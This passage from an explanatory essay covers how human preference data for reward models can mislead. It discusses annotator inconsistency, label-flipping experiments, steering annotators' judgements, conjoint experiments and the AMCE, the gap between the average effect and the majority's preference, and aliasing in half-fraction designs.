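Their proposed remedy is to check whether people give the same answer when the question is repeated, reworded or presented in another order. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but removing any group of annotators will reverse some close votes, so the natural comparison for the 18.6% is the share reversed by removing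 the same number of annotators at random. Inconsistent annotators may also be the ones who see merit on both sides, in which case removing them discards real uncertainty.

A steady answer doesn't show which attribute led to it, as with the coffee cup. These tests only help to decide whether there is a preference to explain.

When labels are unstable, reward models can deteriorate with little visible sign. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16.3% halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for a larger one. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when the reversed labels belonged to the closest pairs, where real people's preferences are likely to be weakest.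 With half of the labels reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, scores still tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.39), so a reward model may rank answers by a superficial attribute even when it has nothing to learn from people.

### Changing the question, or the person who answers it

If the wording of a question shapes the answer, researchers can choose the wording on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's comparisons fit the learning algorithm's assumptions instead of changing the algorithm.

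One of their tasks is a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal and people compare two clips of three moves each. In the first, the car drives away from the goal and collects two coins. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal.

| | Points during the clip | Best possible points afterwards | Total |
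|---|---|---|---|
| Collects coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 41 |
| Heads for the goal | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 |

A person who judges only what happens in the clip should prefer the first, while a person who judges whether the car made good decisions should prefer the second, because the first car threw away 4 points. Most algorithms assume the first kind of judgement. If people are making the second kind, the algorithm may infer that they care more about coins than about the goal, even though everyone agrees on what coins and goals are worth.

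The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one kind of judgement. Showing them the relevant totals worked well, but this requires knowing the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn, so the result shows only that people can follow such a rule. Training people in advance also worked well in the game, but in a follow-up, people trained in one setting failed to apply one of the rules in a new setting, perhaps because the training was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for only some rules in some settings.

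Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say these methods aim to change only how people express what they value. This is plausible for the driving game, where the points were fixed and the original question was unclear about what to judge. A clearer question can reveal a preference the person already had. It is less plausible for someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should warn her about lending money to a friend. If an instruction tells her to reward caution, her answers may become more consistent just because she is following it.

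Being asked for a reason can have a similar effect. Wu cites earlier choice blindness experiments in which people's later choices between faces shifted to match the swapped ones, and people whose political answers the researchers had secretly reversed changed their voting intentions. A reason that was false when someone gave it may therefore come to describe their real preference.

A preference that the question created may last, so checking that a new answer lasts isn't enough. Better evidence would come from choices the owner made before the training, in cases where the question was already clear. If her answers after training agree with those choices, the training has probably helped her express what she already wanted. If they conflict, the researchers have probably taught her a new preference. That may still be acceptable if she endorses it after thinking it over, but the robot would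 then be learning from the researchers as well as from her.

### Inferring the attribute without asking for a reason

Researchers can also find out which attributes affect people's choices without asking them to explain those choices. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option by its attributes, set every attribute at random and independently of the others, and record only what people choose. If lists appear equally often in warm and cold answers, for example, warmth can't explain why people choose answers with lists more often. Cash and Oppenheimer's survey about schools used this design but left out a few unrealistic combinations.

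The usual result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is how much the probability of choosing an option changes when one attribute changes from one value to another, averaged over the option's other attributes, the options it competes with, and the people who choose. With full randomisation, it is a simple difference:

AMCE of lists = P(chosen, given a list) − P(chosen, given prose).

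If people choose 58% of the answers with lists and 42% of those without, the AMCE is 16 percentage points. The method works even if people don't know that lists influenced them. It could even have detected the effect of position on people's choice of stockings, if the researchers had thought to vary position.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the AMCE to political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). In their main example, about 1,400 Americans saw five pairs of imaginary immigrants and chose which one in each pair they would admit to the United States. The immigrants varied in nine attributes, including education, English, occupation, country of origin and previous trips to the country. Better education, fluent English and a job offer raised an applicant's chances, while a past entry without legal authorisation lowered them. Real immigrants with more education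 also tend to speak better English and have different jobs, so it would be hard to separate these influences with an ordinary opinion poll.

The researchers excluded implausible combinations, such as a doctor with no formal education, by allowing some occupations only for applicants with enough schooling. This partly restores the confound between education and occupation, since applicants with little education can't be doctors. To measure the effect of education fairly, the analysis has to compare applicants within the occupations that were open to both education levels being compared.

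People may also infer attributes that the table omits. Someone who reads "doctor" may imagine a high income, and researchers can't tell from the experiment whether the occupation or the imagined income mattered. In a conjoint experiment on chatbot answers, the attributes have to appear in the text itself, and as with any other rewriting method, changing one attribute tends to change others.

### When the average and the majority disagree

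A positive AMCE doesn't necessarily mean that most people prefer the attribute, because the AMCE combines how many people prefer it with how strongly they do. Researchers had often assumed it did, and Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik objected to this in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022).

Suppose five people compare chatbot answers that are either lists or prose, and either warm or cold, with all four kinds equally common. Three choose the warmer answer, and if both are equally warm, they choose a list over prose. The other two always choose prose over a list. When two answers tie on everything a person cares about, that person picks at random.

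| | Chance of choosing a list | Chance of choosing prose | Effect of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who put warmth first | 62.5% | 37.5% | +25 points |
| Two people who insist on prose | 25% | 75% | −50 points |
| Average of all five | 47.5% | 52.5% | −5 points |

The AMCE of lists is −5 points, although three of the five people prefer lists. If two answers differed only in format, the list would win by three votes to two.

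In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023), Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto reply that the AMCE measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what many election researchers want to know. This reading is correct in the example, because switching from prose to a list does lose votes on average. Strong preferences count for more in the AMCE because they decide more contests. Ganter, in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2023), accepts the AMCE for studying what gets chosen but not for describing preferences, and proposes a different measure for preferences.

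The disagreement matters for reward models because most also pool many people's choices. A model trained on these five people would learn to score prose slightly higher. That is a mistake if two people's strong dislike should outweigh three people's mild liking, but randomisation can't settle whether it should. To serve each user separately, a company would need enough choices from each to estimate individual weights.

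### A shortcut that creates a confound

Conjoint experiments can need a lot of answers, because three attributes with two values each make 8 combinations, and ten make 1,024. Experimenters sometimes save effort by testing only half of the combinations, a set called a half-fraction. The half they choose determines which explanations remain possible.

Take the woman who likes headings in long answers and finds them silly in short ones. Add a third attribute, warmth, which she doesn't care about at all. Code each attribute as +1 if the answer has it and −1 if it doesn't, and keep only the four combinations in which

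warmth = headings × length.

| Headings | Long | Warm | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |

The two warm answers average 2.5 and the two cold ones 1.5, but this one-point difference comes from the interaction between headings and length, not warmth. Statisticians say that warmth is aliased with this interaction, because the column for warmth is identical to the product of the other two columns and any calculation that estimates one also estimates the other.

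A different person would give the same four scores. He starts every answer at 1 point, adds 1 if it is long and 1 if it is warm, and ignores headings. More answers from the same half-fraction could never distinguish his rule from hers, just as more large red objects could never separate size from colour. The other attributes have the same problem, because headings are aliased with the interaction of length and warmth, and length is aliased with the interaction of headings and warmth.

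This half-fraction is safe if the experimenter has good reason to believe that the attributes' effects are additive. Otherwise, one combination from the missing half is enough to tell these two people apart. She would give a long, cold answer with headings 3 points, and he would give it 2. A conjoint experiment that randomises all three attributes includes such answers, and with enough of them the AMCE of warmth for her would correctly come out at zero. But her opposite reactions to headings in short and long answers would still cancel out in the average, so the researchers would have to look for that interaction separately.
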